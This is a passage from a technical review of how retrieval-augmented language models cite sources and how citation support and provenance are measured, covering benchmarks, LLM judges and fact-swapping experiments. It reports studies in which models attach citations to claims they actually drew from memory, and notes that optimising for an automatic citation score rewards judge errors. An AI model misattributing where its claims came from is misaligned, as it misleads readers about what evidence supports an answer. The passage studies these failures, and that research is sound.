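A citation to memory lets a reader check whether the sentence follows from the stated knowledge, and it shows which claims need an outside source. It doesn't give the reader a document to open, though, or a way to learn where the model got the fact. For S4, a note that the year came from memory would be more honest than the citation to source 3, but source 3 lets the reader confirm the year, so a system could show both.

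The confidence score is also of limited help in judging a single claim. In the same test, the stated scores differed by about nine percentage points on average from the share of references that were entirely correct. Among statements with a score of 0.8, roughly one in five is likely to contain an error, but the scores don't show which.

The "memory" label can be wrong. Shen and colleagues looked at questions that the documents answered but that the model had seemed unable to answer from memory when sampled earlier. Even after training, 10.5% of the larger model's supposed memories on these questions contained the answer, as did 5.4% of the smaller model's. They conclude that the models had reworded a document and presented it as their own knowledge. Some of these may be real memories that the earlier sampling missed, and distinguishing the two would require an experiment on the model.

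### How a source's label affects its weight

A source's style can change how a model uses it. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the documents in the style of Reddit posts, the smaller model's citation recall fell from 50.4% to 28.8%. The model also declined to answer 12.8% of the questions, up from 0.6%.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of the source label by keeping the content the same. They gave nine open-weight models arithmetic problems with a proposed answer, either as a tool's output or in the user's message. For example, the problem might be 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and the proposed answer 137. All nine models accepted wrong answers more often when they came as tool output. The tool's name had little effect, but models were much more likely to accept a wrong answer when the user's message said "my calculator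 showed" rather than "I believe the answer is", by a median of about 18 percentage points.

Kawada and Kellis describe the effect with a formula for the odds of the proposed answer against the correct one:

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + boost from the evidence

The weight w measures how much of its initial preference a model keeps, and it would be 1 for an ideal reasoner. It was 0.30–0.85 for a user's message but only 0.00–0.44 for tool output. For Gemma-4-E4B, the values were 0.60 and 0.00. If it initially favoured the correct answer by 7.4 to 1, a user's message would reduce this to 3.3 to 1 and tool output to even odds, before adding the boost for the proposed answer. These numbers are for arithmetic, so they may not carry over to retrieved documents.

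The label has this effect whether or not it is true. Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of provenance that a message can have:

- Claimed provenance is what the text states about its own origin, such as a user's mention of a calculator.
- Role-based provenance is the message's position in the conversation, such as the slot for tool output.
- Authenticated provenance is an origin that someone has established outside the text. For instance, a tool can compute a code from its output with a secret key, and other software can verify the code.

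They argue against using a message's text to identify its source, because if a user can write exactly what a calculator would produce, the user's message gets the extra weight that the model gives to calculators. The slot for tool results has the same weakness if outsiders can write into it, as they can when a search tool returns web pages.

A web page that begins "From the audited accounts of Harrow Pumps" may not come from those accounts. If the user uploaded the annual report, the system can record that in its own index, which the text of a web page cannot change. The record shows where the text came from, but the text can still be wrong, as with the misprinted revenue figure in the earlier example.

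### Sources that copy one another

Several genuine sources can also share one unreliable origin. Suppose the trade association took Harrow's founding year from a news site, which took it from an anonymous forum post whose author was guessing. An answer that cites the association and the news site would have two correct citations, since both pages give 1974, but the only evidence for that year would be the forum author's guess.

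*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice this. Its 100 scenarios are about invented people, places and things, so no model could know the answers from training. In each scenario, five pages agree on a claim, and all the citations between them lead back to one weak source. In 96 matched scenarios, at least two independent primary records support the claim. Another language model judged whether each answer presented the claim as established fact.

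Seven of the twelve models accepted the weak claim in 29–96% of the weak scenarios. Among the six worst, 79% of the answers that accepted it mentioned agreement between several sources. The other five models accepted the weak claim in at most 5% of scenarios. They still accepted 79–100% of the well-supported claims, so they were not cautious about everything.

The original source often contained an obvious warning, such as an admission of guessing, so not all of these low rates mean that the models followed the citations. Jiao and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every page had the same neutral style. They changed only two links, so that the pages relied on either one shared origin or two independent ones. The table shows, for six of the models, how many of 100 claims each presented as established.

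| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the first three responded strongly to the links, and none of the six models missing from the table did. Sonnet and Haiku had done well in the main test because they reacted to the wording of the original source.

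A system can also detect the problem but lose that information when it summarizes its sources. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it identified 97 of the 100 weak scenarios as weak or circular. But when it wrote a summary of the pages and then answered from the summary alone, 76 of its answers presented the claim as established. Passing along its verdict in a separate field with the summary cut this to 3. Systems that hand research from one model to another could include such a field too.

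The study is small and uses invented scenarios. Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 documented cases from the real web, too few to estimate how common circular sourcing is. Their scenarios always showed which page cited which, but real pages often copy without a link. A deployed system would have to infer copying from dates and similar wording, and could easily miss some.

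## Measuring whether a source supports a claim

Schreieder and colleagues examined 300 evaluation metrics in their survey, but measurements of support usually follow the same four steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences or claims.
2. Pair each one with the sources to check it against, usually those it cites.
3. Have a judge decide whether the sources support it. The judge can be a person, an entailment model or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade the claim.
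4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Each step involves choices that can change the score. The Harrow Pumps answer can score from 67% to 83% depending on those choices, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Software can easily separate sentences, but a sentence may contain several claims, as S5 does. A judge who can give only one verdict per sentence has to fail all of S5. Splitting S5 into claims lets the judge assess the comparison with the industry separately from the reason.

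A claim can lose its context when it is separated from the rest of the answer, as S2 does. *TriQua* (2026) checks for this by having a language model look for words that refer to something outside the claim. For example, "other conferences" makes sense only if the reader knows which conferences to exclude, and "similar results" needs an earlier result for comparison. A claim fails if the original text explains such a phrase and the claim does not.

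Splitting can also remove the connection between two claims. Suppose a system split S5 into "Harrow Pumps is outgrowing its industry" and "Harrow Pumps has new export contracts". If the annual report mentioned the contracts, both claims would pass, even though no source supported the claim that the contracts caused the growth. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model identify such relationships before it splits a sentence. The model first selects the verifiable part of the sentence and restores its context, and it stops if either step is impossible.

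Some parts of an answer don't need a source. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as verifiable claims can penalise an answer unfairly. The score also depends on how many claims the answer is split into. If a system extracted "Harrow Pumps has revenue" from S1 as an extra claim, a score of 5/6 would rise to 6/7 without any change to the answer. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, therefore call the fineness of the split a consequential modelling choice.

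### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced the ALCE benchmark and two formulas for scoring citations. They treat each sentence as one statement and use an entailment model as the judge. Let C be the set of passages that a sentence s cites, and let φ(text, s) be 1 if the model judges that s follows from the text and 0 otherwise. Then:

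recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

An answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences. Precision applies to each citation c, and it depends on whether the citation is "irrelevant":

c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. An answer's citation precision is the average score of all its citations. In S2, removing either the report's text or the table leaves the sentence unsupported, so both citations count as correct, whereas the precision formula in *MAVIS* would give them only partial credit.

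The table shows two ALCE scores and two claim-based scores for the Harrow answer, with S5 split into its comparison and its cause.

| Measure | Score | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that their cited sources support (citation recall) | 4/5 | S5 |
| Correct citations (citation precision) | 5/6 | The citation in S5 |
| Claims supported by any of the three sources | 5/6 | The cause in S5 |
| Claims both supported by and drawn from the sources | 4/6 | The cause in S5 and the founding year in S4 |

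One score of 5/6 is out of the answer's six citations, and the other is out of its six claims. The page cited in S5 lacks Harrow's revenue figures, so it does not support the comparison made there, but the three sources together do. A reader who follows the citation therefore cannot confirm the comparison.

Checking each claim against only its own citations would also give 4/6, but the founding year would pass and the comparison would fail, the reverse of their results in the last row of the table. That row also requires knowing where each claim came from, which can't be determined by comparing texts.

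These scores assume that the entailment model makes no errors. ALCE evaluates sentences as written, so the model would have to resolve what "That" refers to in S2 and then do the arithmetic. If it wrongly rejected S2, recall would fall to 3/5, and precision would fall to 3/6 because neither of S2's citations would count as correct.

The precision formula can also reject useful citations. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims, where one passage supports both claims and a second passage supports only one. ALCE counts the second passage as irrelevant, although citing it is reasonable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their entailment model cannot detect partial support.

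Neither formula measures whether an answer is useful. A system could copy the top search result, cite it and get an almost perfect score. ALCE therefore also measures fluency and whether the answer contains the expected information.

### People, entailment models and LLM judges

Gao and colleagues found that their automatic verdicts matched people's on 85.1% of the recall judgements and 77.6% of the precision judgements. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. Automatic and human scores were closer when averaged over many answers. For ChatGPT's answers to the ASQA questions, recall was 74.7% using people's judgements and 75.3% using the entailment model's.

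The gap between automatic and human recall scores widened when the system wrote four answers and kept the one with the best automatic recall. Recall was 83.9% when scored by the entailment model and 79.3% when scored by people. Choosing answers by an automatic score also favors those that the entailment model mistakenly scores too high. Any system that uses such a score as a training reward runs the same risk.

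Entailment models also have trouble with long sources. *ALiiCE* points out that several cited passages joined together can exceed the model's input limit, so the model may never receive the sentence that supports the claim.

Researchers usually check automatic judges against human judgments, but people make mistakes too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 entries to a research competition. Both judged whether the first passage cited for each sentence gave it full, partial or no support. When the assessors worked from scratch, they agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. Random labels in the same proportions would have agreed on about 34%. The assessors chose "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o, which chose "partial support" more often than they did.

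Another person then reassessed a sample of the disagreements. For pairs that assessors had labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had accepted claims that were not in the passage, perhaps because they already knew the topic. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. It also gave partial credit to passages that shared only a theme with the claim.

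On other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some assessors may have deferred to GPT-4o, so the higher agreement is weak evidence that its labels were right. Still, the assessors and GPT-4o ranked the competing systems similarly. An LLM judge may therefore be good enough to compare systems even if many of its individual labels are doubtful.

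Judging only the first citation also disadvantages claims that combine sources. In the Harrow answer, S2 could get at most partial support, because the judge would see the report's text without the table.

LLM judges tend to agree with human annotators more often when they have less to interpret. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) paired each clinical claim with an exact quotation. Two annotators checked 70 of these pairs and agreed with the LLM judge on 91% and 89% of them, about as often as they agreed with each other. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked whether sources fully supported 80 claims, and agreed with the LLM judge on 69% of them. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Many of the claims from one system were hard to interpret, and agreement rose to 75% without them.

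The choice of annotator also matters. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with one annotator on 90–95% of claims and with a second, who labelled a different sample, on 80–90%. One judge rejected 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, probably because the judge was stricter about overstatement.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with deliberate errors. In one pair, the claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum, but the cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite one. The judge has to recognise that the textbook is relevant but contradicts the claim.

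The judges' F1 scores for support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. Expensive models were not consistently better than cheap ones. Judges with similar scores still made different mistakes, with some accepting more bad citations and others rejecting more good ones. A product would therefore look better under a lenient judge than under a strict one, even if the judges' F1 scores were equal.

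To create the correct labels, Leung and colleagues had six models judge every pair, and a person reviewed the results. In the 115 cases where the models disagreed about support, each model matched the person's decision only 43–67% of the time, so an LLM judge is least dependable where a second opinion would help most.

### A good scorer on one dataset may fail on another

Developers often choose a scorer because it did well on a published benchmark. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested whether good results on one dataset carry over to others. They ran eight automatic scorers on five datasets in which people had labelled whether the evidence supported a generated statement. The table gives the AUC for four of the scorers. AUC is the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported statement above a random unsupported one, so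 an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Plain entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

BERTScore compares the vectors of the words in two texts, and MiniCheck is a model trained to check claims against documents. The plain entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but was close to guessing on LFQA, which has long answers. BERTScore did the reverse. No scorer stayed close to the best on all four datasets in the main comparison, which excludes HAGRID.

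The entailment model may have failed on LFQA because the evidence is long. It was the best scorer on HAGRID, which also has long answers but much shorter evidence. Doubling the model's input limit on LFQA from 256 to 512 tokens (pieces of words) did not help.

Ding and colleagues also tried choosing the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth. On average, its AUC was 0.17 below that of the best scorer for that dataset. The gap was only 0.04 when they always used MiniCheck, so a specialised checker is a reasonable default. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided the worst failures, with AUCs of 0.73–0.92, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the sampled cases.

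Adding another LLM judge does not remove the need for human labels. Labels from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other on 160 cases (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with human labels (about 0.47). Ding and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of the data on which the scorer will run and using that sample to choose the scorer. They did not test whether a poor choice of scorer would change the ranking of whole RAG systems.

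### When the judge sees only part of a passage

Even a good judge gives wrong verdicts if the software passes it incomplete evidence. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, had to withdraw a finding for this reason. The study used 13 questions about 24 research papers to compare ordinary RAG with a system in which a model rewrote the papers as a wiki in advance, then browsed its pages to answer each question. Cochran preregistered the study by publishing the predictions and scoring rules beforehand.

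Two LLM judges rated each answer as a whole on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ratings of how well the answers connected different papers had a rank correlation of 0.81, but their groundedness ratings were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. An overall impression of groundedness is apparently too vague to measure reliably this way.

Cochran added an analysis that was not preregistered. One model split the answers into claims, and GPT-5.4 compared each cited claim with its cited passages. The first version of the paper reported that the wiki's citations were about twice as likely as the RAG citations to support their claims. However, the scoring script had kept only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. The RAG passages were about 2,500 characters long and the wiki excerpts about 430, so this shortened the evidence for 128 of the 132 cited RAG claims and none of the wiki's.

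| Share of cited claims judged supported | RAG | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, shortened passages | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full passages | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| Two human annotators, 50 claims per system | 78% (both) | 78% and 86% |

With full passages, GPT-5.4 instead scored RAG higher than the wiki, while the annotators' labels did not establish a difference. Cochran withdrew both the claim that the wiki did better and the proposed explanation.

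The corrected scorer still failed the human check. The two annotators agreed on 94 of 100 claims, but GPT-5.4 agreed with one on only 69 and with the other on 65, below the threshold of 70 that Cochran had set in advance. Most of the remaining disagreements were claims that the annotators called supported and GPT-5.4 called partly supported. Comparing the scorer's verdicts with human labels revealed the cut; rerunning the scorer would not have, since only 10–14% of its verdicts changed between runs.

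The comparison is also limited because the wiki's citations lead to wiki pages instead of the original papers. As with the summaries Mody studied, a page can support a claim even if the model misread the paper when writing the page.

### When several places support the same claim

In some benchmarks, annotators mark the "gold" location of the evidence in advance, and software checks whether the system cited it, so no judge has to assess each citation. This takes little effort and gives repeatable results, but it penalises a system that finds the same fact somewhere else. If Harrow's chief executive also gave the 2024 revenue in an opening letter, citing the letter would be as good as citing the table, but a benchmark that marked only the table as gold would count it as an error. The correctness scores that Saxena and colleagues reported have this weakness too.

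In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a benchmark accepts only one source for a fact that appears in several places in a document. They studied two benchmarks of long documents with charts and tables. In one case, a chart on page 7 showed that 92% of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The text on the same page repeated the figure, as did a chart and a sentence on page 34, but the benchmark accepted only the chart on page 7.

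In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the gold location. In the other, 28% had an unmarked passage or image that supplied a required fact by itself. An LLM made these annotations. Two human reviewers checked a sample and found copies it had missed, so the true rates are probably higher, perhaps around a third. Financial reports were especially repetitive, with copies for 14 of 26 questions.

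Accepting the copies changed how systems ranked. When Yuan and colleagues rescored the published citations of 91 systems, 11% of the pairs among the 65 best switched order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th of the 91, and a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model rose from 20th to 4th. The original scoring had favoured systems that cited every copy of a fact over systems that cited one sufficient source.

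One recommendation is that benchmarks list all the equivalent locations for each fact and accept any of them. These lists are hard to produce automatically. Matching numbers and phrases gave many false positives, because a figure such as "41%" can mean different things in different parts of a document. Two small vision-language models did better, but they missed many sentences that repeated a value from a chart.

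Copies also affect experiments that hide a source to see whether the answer depends on it. For facts with copies, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the team hid only the gold location, but not when it hid every known copy. Hiding only that location would have wrongly suggested that those answers did not depend on the document.

### Kinds of support

All these scores give the same credit to every fully supported claim. Sarkar and colleagues argue that this hides differences that matter to readers. They asked four commercial systems for the quarterly revenue of Acme, an invented company whose report gave total revenue of $847.2 million. One system repeated the figure, one quoted it with some surrounding words, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote a sentence about "revenue", which assumes the user meant total revenue. A yes/no label would mark all four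 answers as supported.

The differences are greater when an answer requires interpretation. If a source states that a cat sat on a mat, answering "Where did the cat sit?" with "a mat" is quotation. Concluding that the cat is able to sit is deduction, and concluding that an animal sat on the mat also requires knowing that cats are animals. To answer "Is Acme doing well?" from a report, the system has to decide what counts as doing well, which the report may not specify.

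Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling how a source supports a claim, with categories such as direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on further assumptions. Readers can check a quotation by finding the words in the source, but to check a deduction they have to follow the reasoning. If the support depends on an assumption, they also need to know what it is. Sarkar and colleagues worry that a plain "supported" label could discourage readers from examining how the source supports the claim.

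In the Harrow answer, the comparison in S5 is sound only if the trade association's 6% measures revenue growth over the same year as Harrow's 20%. The score of 5/6 for claims supported by any source also depends on this assumption. If the 6% referred to the number of pumps sold, every figure in the comparison would still match a source, but the comparison would be unsound.

Sarkar and colleagues concede that fine categories may be hard to apply consistently. Almost any inference can be said to rest on an unstated assumption, so the category for assumptions could grow to include nearly everything. Thakur and colleagues found disagreements with only three labels, which suggests that consistency is a serious problem. Sarkar and colleagues propose to gather a long list of candidate relations from earlier research and reduce it to a minimal set. They would keep categories that trained annotators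 can reliably tell apart and whose differences matter in use, for example in a display for readers. The taxonomy is still a proposal, and they leave open how few categories would be enough.

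## Testing whether a claim came from the cited source or from memory

S4 passes every support check because these checks only compare the sentence with the page, and source 3 gives 1974. If the model is asked where it found the year, its answer also needs testing.

Researchers therefore change the prompt, run the model again and check whether the answer or its citations change. Wallat and colleagues set out two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. Altering the relevant fact in the cited document should make the model either change the claim or reach it another way, such as from memory. If adding irrelevant documents doesn't change the answer, it shouldn't change the citations either. They tested the second condition. Abbas and colleagues later tested what happens when the fact changes, and got very different numbers.

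### Planting a claim's words in another document

Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and writes its answer in stages. It predicts which documents are relevant and which it will cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes one with them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test had four steps:

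1. The model answers a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it named Carl Weathers and cited two documents.
2. The researchers copy the cited words, here "Carl Weathers", to the end of another document. In this case it was an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers again with the altered document in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for the same words.

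Command R+ did cite the Nixon article, along with the two documents it had cited before. The table shows how often this happened with each type of document, counting only the cases in which the model wrote the same words again (63–70% of the total).

| Document that received the words | Cases | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| A random document, retrieved for another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
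| A document that the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract says "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", which is easy to misread. The 57% is the share of altered documents that one model cited in the worst of three conditions, not the share of citations in ordinary answers, where nobody has altered the documents. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) nevertheless gives it as a rate for "current attributed RAG systems", which would mean that more than half of the citations in working products were attached to remembered claims.

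The original citations may also have been faithful in many of these cases. Command R+ cites about three documents per statement, so it could have taken the actor's name from one of the first two documents and then added the Nixon article because the name was in it. Still, the experiment shows that a few matching words are often enough to get a document cited.

Adding the missing words to a relevant document might make it support the claim. To check this, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered document. It produced the original words in 14–21% of cases, where they had expected a figure near zero. Given only the documents it had originally cited, the model produced the words in roughly 30–40% of cases, which is surprisingly low if those documents were the real sources. The model's answers evidently vary a lot when the prompt changes, so this check gives only moderate assurance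 that the altered documents lacked the evidence.

### Repeating the test with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could not cite the altered document alongside others. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

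The study also measured how often the models cite a document without planted words. For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and the model was set to give the same answer to the same prompt every time. The four models cited only 17 of 7,625 random documents.

The control made a big difference for documents that Qwen had already cited for another sentence. It had cited all of them before the planting, so citing 79–90% of them somewhere in its answer afterwards isn't evidence of misattribution. When only citations for the claim in question were counted, the planting raised the citation rate by 11–20 percentage points.

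On the main measure, which used relevant but uncited documents, the citation moved to the altered document for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on a fourth dataset with web pages and longer answers. These rates are far below 57%, but the models differ, and Khan and Bhuyan also kept cases where the planted words did not reappear. The rule of one citation per sentence probably lowered the rates too, because the altered document had to displace another one.

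Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a moved citation may not be post-rationalised. They had instructed the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contained planted words from the claim, so a model that cites it could just be following instructions. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation applies.

The model could also have taken Ledger's name from the article about Ledger both times and got only the citation wrong. The planting test shows how a model selects its citations, but not whether the answer came from a document or from memory.

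The same study tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards for correct final answers. Two of the agents moved their citations about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, did so more often on all four datasets, but only one of the differences, 3.0 percentage points, was statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, and the agents had to work from fixed passages instead of searching. Still, one would expect this result from rewards that don't depend on citations.

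### Changing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues test the answer itself. Applied to S4, their method works as follows:

1. Find a number or date that appears in both the answer and the passages, here 1974.
2. Replace it everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false value such as 1946.
3. Ask the model the same question again.
4. See which year it gives. If it answers 1946, it used the passages. If it answers 1974, it used its memory, because 1974 is no longer in the prompt.

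The test excludes any value that also appears in the question, since the model could read it there. It also discards answers that contain neither value, which made up 19–24% of cases.

The main experiment tested six models on 800 ASQA questions, with five retrieved passages per question. Five of the models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and the sixth is Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many of the testable claims came from memory and how often the models cited a passage for claims of each origin.

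| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

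The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited a passage for 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same as for other claims. For example, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three of the passages. Those citations were wrong only because the researchers had changed the year. With the original passages, the same behaviour would have produced correct but post-rationalised citations like the one in S4.

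Most claims followed the passages, sometimes with absurd results. When the edited text moved the first iPhone's release to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. The citation is still faithful because the false year came from the cited passage.

Larger Qwen models tended to answer from memory more often, perhaps because they had memorized more. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), Qwen2.5 models without any documents answered 9.0% of questions correctly at 1.5 billion parameters, 13.6% at 3 billion and 18.5% at 7 billion. But size is not the only influence. Abbas and colleagues found that the 3-billion and 7-billion models answered from memory at almost the same rate, and Llama-3.1-8B did so more often than a Qwen model nearly twice its size.

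### How the size of the change affects the result

For the rates in the table, the researchers moved dates by 18 to 40 years. They also tried smaller and larger changes on two of the models.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

When a source moves an event by 150 years, a model is right not to follow it. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. They consider the smallest change the best approximation of where a claim came from, which makes 4.6% and 8.5% the better estimates for these two models.

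Even a small change to the page creates a conflict with the model's memory that the original prompt did not contain. If the Harrow model answers 1946 after the edit, it may still have relied on memory the first time and switched to the page only when the two differed. If it still answers 1974, it may have taken that date from the original page and rejected 1946 because it contradicted its memory. The test shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, which is only indirect evidence of the source it used when they agreed.

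The largest Qwen model sometimes flagged the edited value. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In about a quarter of its cases, the answer included both the false value and the one from the model's memory, and disputed the source. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

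Three people who did not know the automatic labels judged 120 of this model's answers. Their majority verdict matched the labels 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the people thought a claim came from memory, but it had been labeled as coming from the passages. Most of these answers objected to the source, and such answers are hard to classify under any rule.

The rate for Qwen2.5-7B also depended on the prompt, rising from 5.4% with no example answers to 12.6% with four. Varying the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

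### An error that roughly doubled the rates

In the first version of the experiment, the software replaced values in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore give the year as 2029 in its body. If the model answered 2016, it might have read the year in the title, but the software recorded the answer as coming from memory.

Abbas and colleagues found the error when people checked the labels. The checkers disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and the error caused 15 of those disagreements. Correcting it lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2% and the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 22.3% to 15.7%. Any experiment that replaces facts can have the same error if the original fact remains in a caption, a file name or the question.

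The corrected rates are still based on narrow evidence. The method needs a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, and about 70% of the ASQA answers had one. On two other datasets, only 16.5% and 21.8% of the answers did. Qwen2.5-7B's rates on those datasets, 4.5% and 2.4%, are based on four and three claims from memory, respectively. Nobody knows whether the rates would be similar for names, explanations or causal claims like the one in S5. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about today's leading systems.

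In an appendix, Abbas and colleagues explain why their range of 1.2% to 15.7% is so far below the 12% to 57% that Wallat and colleagues reported. The two experiments detect different behaviour, since the one by Wallat and colleagues finds citations that follow planted words, while theirs finds answers that ignore the passages. The 57% figure also came from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour. They also mention the error with the titles, which had put their own early rates at 12–22%, within the range Wallat and colleagues reported. That error explains why the two studies seemed to agree at first, but it cannot explain the figures for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues did not replace any facts.

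### Why the entailment models failed

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment models could identify claims that came from memory. They scored each claim against every passage and kept the highest support score. The main entailment model had an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 across the six answering models, no better than chance. Three other entailment models did not do reliably better, nor did checking Qwen2.5-7B's claims against only the passages it had cited.

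They argue that such checks must fail because a model that answers from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. This is right about S4, but it does not explain the experiment, in which the entailment models read the edited passages. For all 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's memory claims, the cited passage lacked the value the model had given. A competent checker should have noticed that the claim about *Smokey and the Bandit* gave 1977 and the passage gave 1952.

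The result therefore reflects how badly these entailment models handle conflicting numbers more than it reflects provenance. A better checker could do well in this experiment and still be useless for S4, where the page and the model's memory agree.

### Measuring influence by removing a source

The simplest method of context attribution, leave-one-out, removes one source at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes, much like the necessity term in the *SelfCite* reward. As Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) define it in *AttriBoT*, the score of source sᵢ is

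score(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where R is the answer, Q the question and C all the sources. The model does not write a new answer. It only computes the probability of the existing one, once with every source and once more for each source removed. A hundred sentences therefore need 101 runs.

Liu and colleagues reduce this computation by reusing calculations that the runs have in common and by testing whole paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the important ones. They also compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. Together, these shortcuts can make the method more than 300 times faster. The smaller model's scores closely track the larger one's on questions with supplied documents, but using it seems risky for tracing claims to memory. A small model may not have learned the founding year of Harrow Pumps and may need the page, even if the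 large model that wrote S4 did not need it.

*ContextCite*, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sources at once. It includes or leaves out each sentence at random, computes the probability p of the original statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

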